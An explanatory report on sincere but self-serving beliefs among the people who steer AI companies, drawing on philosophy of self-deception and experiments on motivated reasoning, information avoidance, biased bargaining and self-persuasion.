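# Sincere but self-serving beliefs in the people who steer AI development

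## What a sincere but self-serving belief is

A self-serving belief is one that a person holds partly because it benefits them, whether in money, power, status or self-image. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied such beliefs. They now matter in practice in artificial intelligence because people who lead AI companies often argue that building powerful AI quickly, and building it themselves, is best for the world. They may believe this sincerely, and it may be true, but it also serves their interests.

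The classic example comes from the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old and not very well built, and it had often needed repairs. The owner had doubts about it, which made him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. He talked himself out of them by reasoning that the ship had come through many voyages and storms and would come home from this one too, that Providence would protect the families on board, and that it was ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors of dishonesty. He reached a "sincere and comfortable conviction" that the ship was safe. He watched it leave with a light heart, and he collected the insurance money when it sank in mid-ocean.

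The owner is *sincere* in the sense that he believes what he says and would act on it even if he stood to lose by it. Clifford stipulates this, but the story doesn't test it, because the owner stayed ashore and was insured. Neil Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) gives a better example, a businesswoman who takes out a loan despite signs that her business will fail, because she believes that things are picking up.

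The shipowner's belief is self-serving because it saved him the price of an overhaul and he came to hold it partly for that reason. He reached it by *motivated reasoning*, thinking in which the wish to reach a certain conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. This led him into *self-deception*, in which a person comes to believe something against the evidence they have, because they want it to be true. Motivated reasoning doesn't always lead to self-deception, because the evidence may support the conclusion the person wanted to reach.

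Clifford then changes the story so that the ship was sound and made many more safe voyages. He thinks the owner is just as guilty, because guilt depends on how the owner got his belief, not on whether it turned out to be true. That standard is severe, but one can reject it and still accept that a self-serving belief can be true, because a belief's origin doesn't determine its truth.

### Lies, mistakes and beliefs that happen to pay

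If the owner stood on the quay and told the emigrants that the ship was seaworthy, they couldn't tell which of four quite different kinds of man he was.

A person who makes a self-serving claim may be lying. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an alleged example from the AI industry. Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified under oath that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. If Altman knew the statement was false, it was a lie, and the psychology of sincere belief does not apply. If he had misunderstood the lawyers, it was a mistake. Murati's testimony supports the first reading, but she could not know for certain what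 he believed.

Or the man on the quay is Clifford's owner, who believes what he says because he wanted to.

The shipowner may instead have made an honest mistake. In *Real Self-Deception*, the philosopher Alfred Mele (1998) lists several "cold" sources of error, which don't involve a wish. For instance, people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may think far more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter, though nobody benefits from believing this. An owner could overrate his ship in the same way, because he vividly remembers the storms it survived and has never watched a timber rot.

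Finally, he may have paid for the overhaul, heard from a competent shipwright that the ship was sound, and correctly believed it. This belief also earns him money, but that isn't why he holds it.

We could tell these men apart by changing what each stands to gain. If we offered them all a place on the voyage, only the liar would have a reason to refuse. If they instead profited from finding faults, the motivated believer would start to notice the soft timbers. The honestly mistaken man would stay confident until somebody showed him the rot, and the man with the sound ship would stay confident throughout. Outsiders can seldom run this experiment on the head of an AI company, whose incentives tend to favor the same beliefs year after year.

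A self-serving motive does not show that a belief is false. The writer C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for assuming that a man is wrong and then explaining how he became so silly. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis tells the reader to check the claim first, as one would check a sum, and to look for psychological causes only after finding an error. The advice is good but hard to follow when the person with the motive also holds the evidence needed to check the claim, as AI companies do with much of the evidence about their own models.

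Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability, shows what a motive does in that situation. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds that the ship is unsound are 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%), and a carpenter is four times as likely to report soft timber if the ship is unsound as if it is sound, the new odds are 4 to 4 (a probability of 50%).

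If an owner would call the ship sound whatever her condition, his assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. His motive makes his assurance uninformative, but it isn't evidence that the ship is unsound. Anyone who wants to know her condition still has to ask the carpenter.

### Must self-deceivers first know the truth?

Clifford says that the shipowner "knowingly and willingly worked himself into that frame of mind". This is close to what philosophers call the intentional view, on which people who deceive themselves know the truth and deliberately make themselves believe the opposite, much as they might deceive someone else.

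The view raises two puzzles. A self-deceiver would have to believe both that the ship is unsound (as deceiver) and that it is sound (as victim), which looks impossible. He would also have to trick someone who already knows what the trick is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out defenders' answers. One is that the deception can be spread over time. For example, an official destroys the records of his own wrongdoing and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget that he did so. A year later he reads the diary and believes he is innocent. This works, but few real cases look like it. Another answer, which the philosopher Donald Davidson developed, is that a boundary inside the mind separates the conflicting attitudes. This solves the puzzles, but many philosophers find such a division even harder to understand.

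Mele thinks that the comparison with ordinary deceit was the error. On his account, four conditions are enough for a person to deceive himself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats the relevant data in a way that his motives bias.
3. That biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The data he has support the opposite belief better.

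The list does not include an intention to deceive or earlier knowledge of the truth. Mele describes several ways a wish can lead someone to a belief, and the shipowner could have followed all of them. He could read the ship's many repairs as routine upkeep, when without the wish he would have seen them as a warning. He could even count a storm that strained the hull as proof of the ship's strength. He could let his attention drift whenever the subject became unpleasant. And he could ask a captain who loved the ship for an opinion but never get round to asking a shipwright.

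Critics object that Mele's account doesn't explain why wishes bias belief only some of the time, since people badly want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Mele replies that it depends on how much a mistake seems to matter to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who loves a certain chocolate and hopes that its maker doesn't exploit farmers. As a customer, he believes this easily. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation and would lose credibility by being wrong, he would be far more alert to signs of exploitation, though his wish would be the same. The reply is plausible but incomplete, since even people who have little to lose by being wrong don't always deceive themselves.

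Another objection is that a person's behaviour can show that they know the truth. For example, a student says that she is doing well in biology, yet she never looks at her quiz results and hurries away when the teacher wants to talk to her. Mele answers that she would act like this even if she only suspected that she was doing badly. He later added two conditions to his sufficient conditions, that the person consciously sees a significant chance that the belief is false and that they wrongly think they reached it through careful, critical reasoning. Both fit the shipowner rather well.

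The student is also close to *wilful ignorance*, which is choosing not to obtain information that would make a preferred action harder to justify. The philosopher Richard Holton uses self-knowledge to distinguish this from self-deception. Someone who would readily admit to ignoring certain data is wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived.

From here on, this report uses "self-deception" in Mele's weaker sense, but without requiring the belief to be false. (Mele regards that requirement as a point about the word "deceived", with no special importance for how self-deception works.) The weaker sense is more practical because nobody can establish from outside what a chief executive once knew and then buried, whereas experiments and company records can show how people handle evidence. Dropping the falsity requirement is also practical, because many beliefs about advanced AI concern the future and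 can't yet be shown to be false. Calling someone self-deceived in this sense is a milder accusation than it is in everyday speech.

### Who steers AI development, and what they stand to gain

A *frontier AI company* develops the most capable AI models of its time. Its founders and chief executive steer it most directly, but its directors, investors and heads of safety also influence it, as do the government officials who regulate or promote the industry. All of them can have a *conflict of interest*, a situation in which a person's duty to judge fairly and their personal gain can favor different decisions. Having one is not misconduct, and people with conflicts of interest often judge well.

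The financial interest is the easiest to see. Each of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, owned roughly 240 million shares shortly before the company listed on the stock market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each stake at about $14 billion at the last private price. The seven include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Chris Olah, who leads the company's research into how its models work internally.

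All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their stakes to philanthropy. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Keeping the pledge would still leave $2.8 billion of a $14 billion stake. More importantly, the founders could give away money without giving up power. They jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a founder who gave away 98% of his or her stake would still help decide how to use those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board, which limits the founders' power but does not remove it.

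Altman is the best evidence that money isn't the only interest involved. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, and he now calls that a mistake that has damaged trust in him. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported that when an interviewer asked whether he does the job for power, Altman said that this "would be closer to true", and also spoke of having the most interesting and impactful job in the world and of leaving a mark. A leader's lack of equity is therefore weak evidence that he has no interest in building AI. Altman also has financial interests outside OpenAI equity, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, pointed to possible conflicts from his extensive personal investments. Park (2026), in *Chi è Greg Brockman*, put the fortune of Altman's co-founder Greg Brockman at $25.5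 billion.

A board can have a financial stake in a company even if none of its directors own shares. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A foundation director who votes to slow the company down may shrink the charity's endowment. Investors want a return. Officials want jobs and tax revenue for their region, and national politicians don't want to lose to China, as Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching project, noted in early 2025.

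Status, belonging and self-image are harder to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, discuss them in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mention high salaries, the respect of important people and the fame of being on the winning team, but they think such incentives explain less than cynics suppose. They give more weight to ordinary optimism and to a *selection effect*, in which a group's beliefs reflect who joined or rose in it rather than anyone changing their mind. They write that some people in 2015 did think making superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of those people founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares are committed opponents of the AI companies, and they label parts of their account as guesses.

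A head of safety is perhaps in the most delicate position. Someone in that job who concludes that the company should not be building its next model might also have to believe that years of their own well-meant work had helped a dangerous project, and then leave the colleagues who did that work with them.

### The decisions at stake

If these interests do damage, they do it in *safety trade-offs*, decisions in which reducing risk means giving up speed, money or competitive position. One such decision is when to release a model, which typically arises in reviews like the one Murati described. Another is how much staff and computing power to devote to safety rather than to making models more capable. Companies also decide which tests to run. They have a reason to avoid a test that might delay a launch, and skipping it for fear of the result is wilful ignorance.

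The largest trade-off is whether to slow down. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). He has also said the company is ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Both involve real costs. But a private company can train new models as fast as a public one, so postponing the listing is weak evidence that OpenAI is willing to slow the technology itself.

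Clifford's shipowner might say that he is certain his ship is safe but will have her examined anyway, because so many lives depend on her. Clifford agrees that he should, since even a man who can't help his belief can choose what to do about it. But Clifford doubts that this is enough, because nobody who holds a strong belief on one side of a question, or even wishes to hold one, can investigate it as fairly and completely as a person in real doubt. At an AI company, the people who choose the safety tests and interpret the results often wish to hold such a belief.

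## How interests change which evidence is sought, weighed and remembered

Clifford suspected that a person who wants to hold a belief can't investigate it fairly. Psychologists and economists have since tested this, mostly on students and online volunteers with a few dollars or a little pride at stake. They have studied what people choose to find out, how they judge what they find, and what they remember later.

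The usual starting point is a psychology review, Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda argued that people who want to reach a certain conclusion still try to be rational, and look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They accept the conclusion if they can build such a case, and often have to give it up if they can't.

People who want to reach a conclusion are biased in how they build the case for it. They search their memory for facts and rules that would support it, and they use only part of what they know, without noticing that a different wish would have led them to use a different part. For example, a student who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall her successes more readily than her failures, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She then has real reasons for her belief and doesn't feel that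 she has cheated.

Kunda supports this partly by showing how little beliefs move. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, people did a boring task and then, at the experimenters' request, described it as enjoyable and exciting. Afterwards they rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with the rating of about −0.45 expected otherwise. They had come to like the task a bit, but far less than they had said. In a similar experiment, people who endorsed a law limiting free speech were then less opposed to it than other people, but they still opposed it. People seem to have consulted what they already thought, which limited how much their beliefs could change.

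If people need a justification that looks reasonable, then their wishes should influence their beliefs most when the evidence is ambiguous. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found this pattern in self-ratings, where people are more likely to think they are above average on a vague trait, which they can define to their own advantage, than on a trait with a clear meaning. The effect shrinks when researchers supply a definition.

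The head of an AI company could not believe that a model works if it crashes on every request. It is much less clear whether a model that behaved well in testing will still do so when it has more freedom and meets untested situations, so a leader can reasonably defend several answers, and several definitions of "safe".

Self-interest can also affect which comparisons people choose. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side's negotiators listed the school districts they considered comparable to their own, and they tended to list ones that helped their case. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) points out that this was not an experiment and that the negotiators may have answered strategically. Still, there is no single correct list of comparable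 districts, so a negotiator could have picked a convenient one in good faith. An AI company judging whether it is careful enough can likewise choose to compare itself with an airline or with its most reckless competitor.

### Choosing not to find out

Kunda's review mostly leaves aside the question of which information people go looking for. Economists have studied that with simple games about money.

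In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), students chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One option paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other paid each of them $5. When choosers could see all these amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

Another group of choosers saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the original ones or the reverse, and that if they were reversed, the $6 option would be better for both people. They could click a button to find out, at no cost, but 44% didn't. Among choosers whose hidden payoffs were the original ones, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% of the people who had seen all the payoffs from the start.

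These groups were small, with 19 choosers who saw everything and 32 who had to click, but many researchers have since run versions of the game. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from such experiments, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. It found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act altruistically when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters gave them the information.

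Some of the people who don't click may just be in a hurry. If that were the whole story, though, those who did click would be a fairly random group and should act much like people who received the information without asking. Vu and colleagues found that they were about 7 percentage points more generous. This is what we would expect if some people who would have felt obliged to share had stayed ignorant to avoid the obligation. (It could also be that attentive people are kinder.)

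The games measure people's choices rather than their beliefs. A chooser who takes the $6 without clicking doesn't need a false belief, because she can truthfully say she didn't know her choice would hurt anyone. An AI company that skips a test is in a similar position but has a better excuse, since tests take staff time and computing power while the button was free. The excuse is sometimes valid, because not every test is worth running.

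Interests can also affect what people look into even when no one is avoiding evidence. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence. The developers concentrated on risks close to the product, such as inaccuracy, which 19 of them brought up, and paid less attention to risks further downstream, such as job losses. They hesitated over safeguards that would make a product less valuable or delay it, and they had no reliable way to check whether the safeguards they did use were working.

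This shows how a company could learn a lot about the risks that threaten its sales and rather little about other risks. It doesn't show that the developers believed something because it suited them, and preventing job losses is arguably not a developer's responsibility.

### Reading the same file from two sides

People can also look at the same evidence and see different things. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a contentious football game between their teams and counted the fouls. Each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own team than the other side's supporters did. This suggests that what the students wanted to see affected what they saw, but the two groups also differed in many other ways, since the students had chosen their universities and had long been fans.

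In a better test, researchers assign the sides themselves. George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues did this in 1993 with a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony and made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. A judge who had read the same material had awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know the amount. Each student privately wrote down what they thought the judge had awarded and what would be fair. Each pair then had half an hour to settle. If they failed, the judge's award applied and both sides paid legal costs.

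According to McAdams (1998), who reviewed the experiment, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher on average than defendants did. The gap was nearly half of the actual award, although both sides knew they had read the same pages. The students had very little money at stake, since $10,000 on paper was worth $1 to them.

The further apart two students were, the less likely they were to settle. But this might have had another cause. For example, a stubborn student might both exaggerate his prospects and refuse to compromise.

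*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment that varied when students learned which side of a legal case they were on. Some learned their side before reading the case. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the case, predicted the award and judged what would be fair. Of the pairs who knew their side while reading, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. McAdams notes that plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions differed only when they had known their side while reading.

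The order matters because it separates bias from lying. All the students negotiated with the same information and the same money at stake, so they had the same reasons to bluff. They differed in whether they already had a side when they formed their view of the case. If the students who knew their side early had only been bluffing, the others should have bluffed just as much and failed to settle just as often. The students also had a reason to be honest in their private predictions, because they earned a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the judge's award. The researchers' explanation, as Autor puts it, is that it's easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made.

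Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with MBA students, whose results counted towards a course grade. Those who simply learned their side, read the file and negotiated were $21,783 apart in their predictions, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. (Having students list the weaknesses in their own case removed most of this gap.)

The effect may be smaller than these experiments suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their side early again settled less often, but by a much smaller margin than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favored a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless consider the replication successful. They found that the way students weighed the legal arguments fully accounted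 for the lower settlement rate. These results seem to justify some confidence in the direction of the effect and much less in its size.

The lawsuit experiments put people on one side of a dispute, which isn't quite the position of someone who is supposed to judge fairly. Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, came closer to that position by studying financial advice. An adviser recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on the choice. Some advisers learned which investment would pay them before they evaluated the two, while others learned only after a private evaluation. Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors* reported more than 2,000 participants.

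Advisers in both groups could knowingly recommend the worse investment to earn the commission. Those who learned about the commission first gave more biased advice, so lying alone doesn't explain the result. Learning about it first also changed their beliefs about the investments and which one they preferred. Gneezy and colleagues then varied how easily advisers could justify a biased recommendation. The bias persisted when advisers had only a minimal justification but disappeared when they had none, as Kunda's account predicts.

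Almost every top executive at a frontier AI company already knows what a launch is worth when they open the safety evaluation, unlike the adviser who learned about the commission last.

Leaders badly need to know how their models behave, but a need for accuracy doesn't necessarily remove bias. Kunda describes an experiment in which people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person, remembered more about them and liked them better, but the extra attention didn't explain the extra liking. Kunda suggests that participants wanted an accurate picture of their date and also wanted the date to be nice. The head of an AI company has similarly mixed motives about a new model.

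### How small biases add up

A bias in weighing evidence can be mild at each step and still have a large effect. Suppose a leader starts with even odds that a model is safe. They then see ten independent test results, five favorable and five unfavorable, and each result should shift the odds by a factor of two. A fair judge multiplies the odds by 2 five times and divides them by 2 five times:

1 × 2⁵ ÷ 2⁵ = 1

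The odds are still even, so the judge ends where they began, at 50%.

Now suppose that the leader gives bad results half weight. Two such results should count as much as one result at full weight, so each of them divides the odds by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. The calculation becomes:

1 × 2⁵ ÷ (√2)⁵ = 32 ÷ 5.66 ≈ 5.66

Odds of 5.66 to 1 are a probability of about 85%.

This leader could honestly say that every bad result made them less confident. But their errors all favor the conclusion that the model is safe, so the errors add up as more evidence comes in. After ten good and ten bad results, they would be 97% sure that the model is safe, although the evidence is balanced. After five good and ten bad results, they would be 50% sure, when a fair judge would be about 3% sure.

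Not looking for evidence has a similar effect. A leader who weighs every result fairly but never runs two of the five tests that would have turned out badly ends up at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Forgetting two of the bad results gives the same answer. The biases can also combine. A leader who skips one of these five tests and gives the other four results half weight reaches 8 to 1, or 89%.

The half weight is only an illustration, because these experiments didn't measure how AI executives weigh safety tests. Giving bad results less weight can also be correct, for instance if a test often raises false alarms.

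### What people remember

Memory is central to Kunda's account, and some of the most direct evidence for it concerns what people recall about themselves. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. They then asked the students for memories from their own lives that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. Students led to see introversion as desirable recalled more memories of being introverted, and recalled them faster.

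In other experiments that Kunda reviews, people who had come to believe that brushing their teeth or consuming caffeine was bad for their health reported having done it less often recently than people who believed it was good for them. This evidence is weaker because people may have inferred their past behavior from what they now thought was sensible, without searching their memories in a biased way.

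Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, studied how feedback affects people's beliefs over time. Participants took an intelligence test and learned how they had done compared with a few other people in their group. Shortly afterwards, both good and bad feedback had changed their beliefs about their rank. A month later, the good feedback still had its effect, but the effect of the bad feedback had faded. Participants also recalled bad feedback less well than good feedback. Ordinary forgetting would not explain why the bad feedback faded more.

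If this happens outside the laboratory too, a leader could take a warning seriously in a meeting and honestly remember little of it a month later. The people who gave the warning might then suspect that the leader had only pretended to listen. Companies keep written records, but these help only if somebody rereads them. Zimmermann's participants were protecting their self-image, not their income, but managers also seem to remember their own results as better than they were.

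### How much of this is due to motive?

Evidence that people generally give good news more weight than bad is mixed, even in tests with simple signals whose reliability everyone knows, where the effect should be easy to show. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, found that people responded to good news about their own intelligence or looks roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but responded less, and less predictably, to bad news.

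Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared how people updated their beliefs about their own performance, about money, and about matters in which they had no stake. They departed from Bayes' rule in much the same way in all these cases, which suggests that wishful thinking was not the cause. Barron (2021), in *Belief Updating*, studied only financial news and found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news. On average, people's updating was close to Bayes' rule.

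Kunda's account can explain some of this. People have much less room to argue about what a signal means when they know exactly how reliable it is than when they are reading 27 pages of testimony. But this explanation could be used to excuse almost any failure to find the bias. It also doesn't explain why Eil and Rao found an asymmetry with fairly clear signals.

Not all the well-known findings replicate. In a game that Di Tella and colleagues reported in 2015, players who could take more money from other participants came to believe that more of those participants had behaved unfairly, which would have made taking the money easier to justify. Other researchers ran a slightly different version, with enough players for an 80% chance of detecting the original effect, and didn't find the bias.

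A more basic objection is that people may judge evidence differently because they started with different beliefs, rather than because they want different things. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make this argument about research on political beliefs in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s had already argued that prior beliefs and expectations could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning.

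Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and Ben thinks there is a 90% chance. Neither cares which is true. Both think a new safety test is equally likely to be sound or broken. A sound test always gives the right result, and a broken one gives a random result. The test reports that the model is unsafe.

By Bayes' rule, Anna should now think the test has a 17% chance of being sound, and Ben should think it has a 64% chance. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, but an observer who knew that Anna worked for the company that made the model might easily accuse her of motivated reasoning for dismissing the test as probably broken.

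This objection largely doesn't apply to the lawsuit and commission experiments. The researchers randomly chose who would be on which side, or who would learn about the commission first, so the groups should have had similar beliefs to begin with.

But random assignment to a side doesn't show that wanting that side to win caused the difference. Spamann (2024) assigned law students to one side of a dispute. More than half of those on the petitioner's side predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side. The bias appeared within 40 minutes. Spamann attributes it to coherence-based reasoning, in which people who face conflicting evidence adjust their assessment of each piece until everything fits a single story. On this account, people assigned to a side more naturally start from that side's story and then assess the evidence to fit it, even if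 they don't care who wins.

In an experiment reported in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2012), participants took a side in a case but knew that the judge had already decided it, so their own verdicts couldn't change the outcome. Their verdicts still leaned towards the side they were on, and they adjusted their view of the evidence to match.

The commission experiments are harder to explain this way, because the advisers weren't on anyone's side. Their job was the same whichever investment paid them, and only the commission gave them a reason to favor one. A commission might still work partly by making one investment the obvious one to look at first. Wishes and starting points probably both matter, and the remedy depends on how much each contributes. Selling a leader's shares should help if the bias comes mainly from owning them, but the leader would still be biased afterwards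 if it comes from having spent years arguing for the company.

The objection about prior beliefs applies fully to the leaders of AI companies, because they were not assigned to their jobs at random. Someone who founds such a company probably already thought that the technology could be made safe, so they may have good reason to doubt a test that suggests otherwise, just as Anna did.

Given her prior beliefs, Anna was entitled to think that the test was probably broken, but she still should have become more worried about the model. On her own assumptions, the result was three times as likely if the model was unsafe, so her estimate of the danger should have risen from 10% to 25%. This suggests asking leaders, before a result comes in, how much a bad one would change their estimate. If a leader says that it would rise from 10% to 25%, but it rises only to 11% after the bad result, their prior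 beliefs can't explain the difference.

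## Convincing oneself in order to convince others

Leaders of AI companies spend much of their time persuading other people, and this may change what they believe. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested why in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals gain by deceiving each other, natural selection should make them better at spotting deception. It should then favor deceivers who are partly unaware of their own deception, because they are less likely to give themselves away.

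*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest version of the idea. A conscious liar may show signs of lying, and has to keep both the truth and the false story in mind, which takes effort. Someone who believes the false story avoids both problems. If other people find out that the story is false, they may punish him less than they would punish a liar. People who overrate themselves also display more confidence than they should, which von Hippel and Trivers think has many social advantages.

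Suppose a founder privately thinks there is a 40% chance that her company can make a very powerful AI system safe, but investors would give her more money if she said 70%. She could lie and say 70%, but investors might notice. If she came to believe 70% herself, she could say it sincerely, and investors would have no lie to detect.

Researchers can test separately whether the prospect of persuading others shifts people's beliefs towards what they want to say, and whether that shift makes them more persuasive. The shift alone could impair a leader's judgement. If it also makes leaders more persuasive, they have less reason to correct their error, because they benefit from it.

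### Interviews after an intelligence test

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) separates these questions best. In Munich, 288 people took a short intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 in later face-to-face interviews by convincing other people that they had done well, while the other half didn't yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, and answering honestly gave them the best chance of a prize.

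Only half of the participants could be in the top two, so an accurate group would have averaged about 50%. Those who didn't know about the interviews averaged 57.8%, while those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%.

This difference of 4.2 percentage points stops being statistically significant if one leaves out a single person in the comparison group, who gave an estimate of 5%. But when the researchers repeated this part of the experiment with 400 new people, they found a larger difference of 6.4 points. Across both experiments, the difference was about 6 points, or 0.31 standard deviations, which is a fairly small effect.

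Testing whether confidence persuades is harder, because confident people may also be cleverer or more charming. Schwardmann and van der Weele dealt with this by giving the contestants unreliable feedback before the interviews. A computer showed each contestant a ball, which had a 75% chance of being black if the contestant was in the top two and a 25% chance otherwise, so a black ball was good news but sometimes wrong. Two people who had done equally well could therefore go into their interviews with different beliefs by luck.

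The people who hadn't known about the interviews now played employers and could win money by judging the contestants accurately. Each contestant said one sentence, which gave the probability that they were in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language.

For each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence, the employer's estimate rose by 0.32 points. The increase was still 0.29 points after controlling for the number the contestant had said aloud, which a liar could also have made high, although the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.55). The employers therefore seem to have responded to something in the contestants' manner as well, as Trivers would expect.

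We can combine the two results to get a rough idea of what self-deception earned these contestants. Expecting an interview raised their confidence by 4.2 points, and each point was worth 0.32 points in the employer's eyes:

4.2 × 0.32 ≈ 1.3

The contestants gained a little over one percentage point, or about two if we use the 6-point difference from both experiments. This is a small advantage in any one meeting, though it could decide a close contest.

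If the hypothesis is right, a sincere belief should help most with an audience that is good at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, the employers first took a three-minute course in lie detection. These employers didn't seem to respond to confidence at all, and they picked out the people who had done well. This would count against the hypothesis, but the randomization failed in these sessions and very few contestants received misleading feedback, so the data can hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele reported the result but didn't draw a conclusion from it.

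### Debaters who did not choose their side

Overrating one's own test score is a rather mild false belief about oneself. Leaders of AI companies also make claims about the world, for example about how dangerous a technology is.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether persuading others changes beliefs of this kind. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. At these competitions, the organizers announce a motion, randomly assign each team to argue for or against it, and give the debaters 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and rewarded accuracy.

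One motion, for instance, was that the EU's introduction of freedom of movement was regrettable. The debaters had to say how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of open borders. A figure above 35% would help the side arguing for the motion.

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers were 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that would help its case. They were also 6 points apart on whether teams arguing for the motion in other rooms would win. That question excluded the debater's own room, so confidence in their own skill gave debaters no reason to favor their side.

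These debaters knew that their sides were assigned at random, so they couldn't take the assignment as a sign that their side was right. They then spent an hour listening to the other side. Afterwards they could list more opposing arguments (3.5 on average at the online tournaments, up from 2.8). But the gap on factual statements only narrowed to 5 points, and the gap on who would win was 8 points.

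Debaters with more years of practice shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as less experienced ones, but shifted their beliefs about which side would win just as much. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Even with the larger prize, however, the debaters' errors cost them only about €2 on average, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if they had a lot to lose.

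The shifts in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. When debaters divided money between charities, some of which supported one side of the motion, there was no clear effect before the debate and a small one afterwards. The average effect across all three measures was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the laboratory effects were larger because journals preferred striking results and researchers had picked tasks that left plenty of room for self-persuasion. The effects among company leaders are probably also much smaller than in the laboratory.

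The competitions offer only weak evidence that believing helps people persuade. Debaters whose beliefs already fit their side before they learned which side it was got slightly higher scores from the judges, but this could easily be chance.

### Looking for something good to say

People who plan to persuade may also look for different evidence. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid some people to write messages that made a man called Mark look good, and others to write messages that made him look bad. Everyone first watched videos of him and could decide when to stop. When the first videos showed Mark behaving badly, people who had to praise him tended to keep watching until he did something good.

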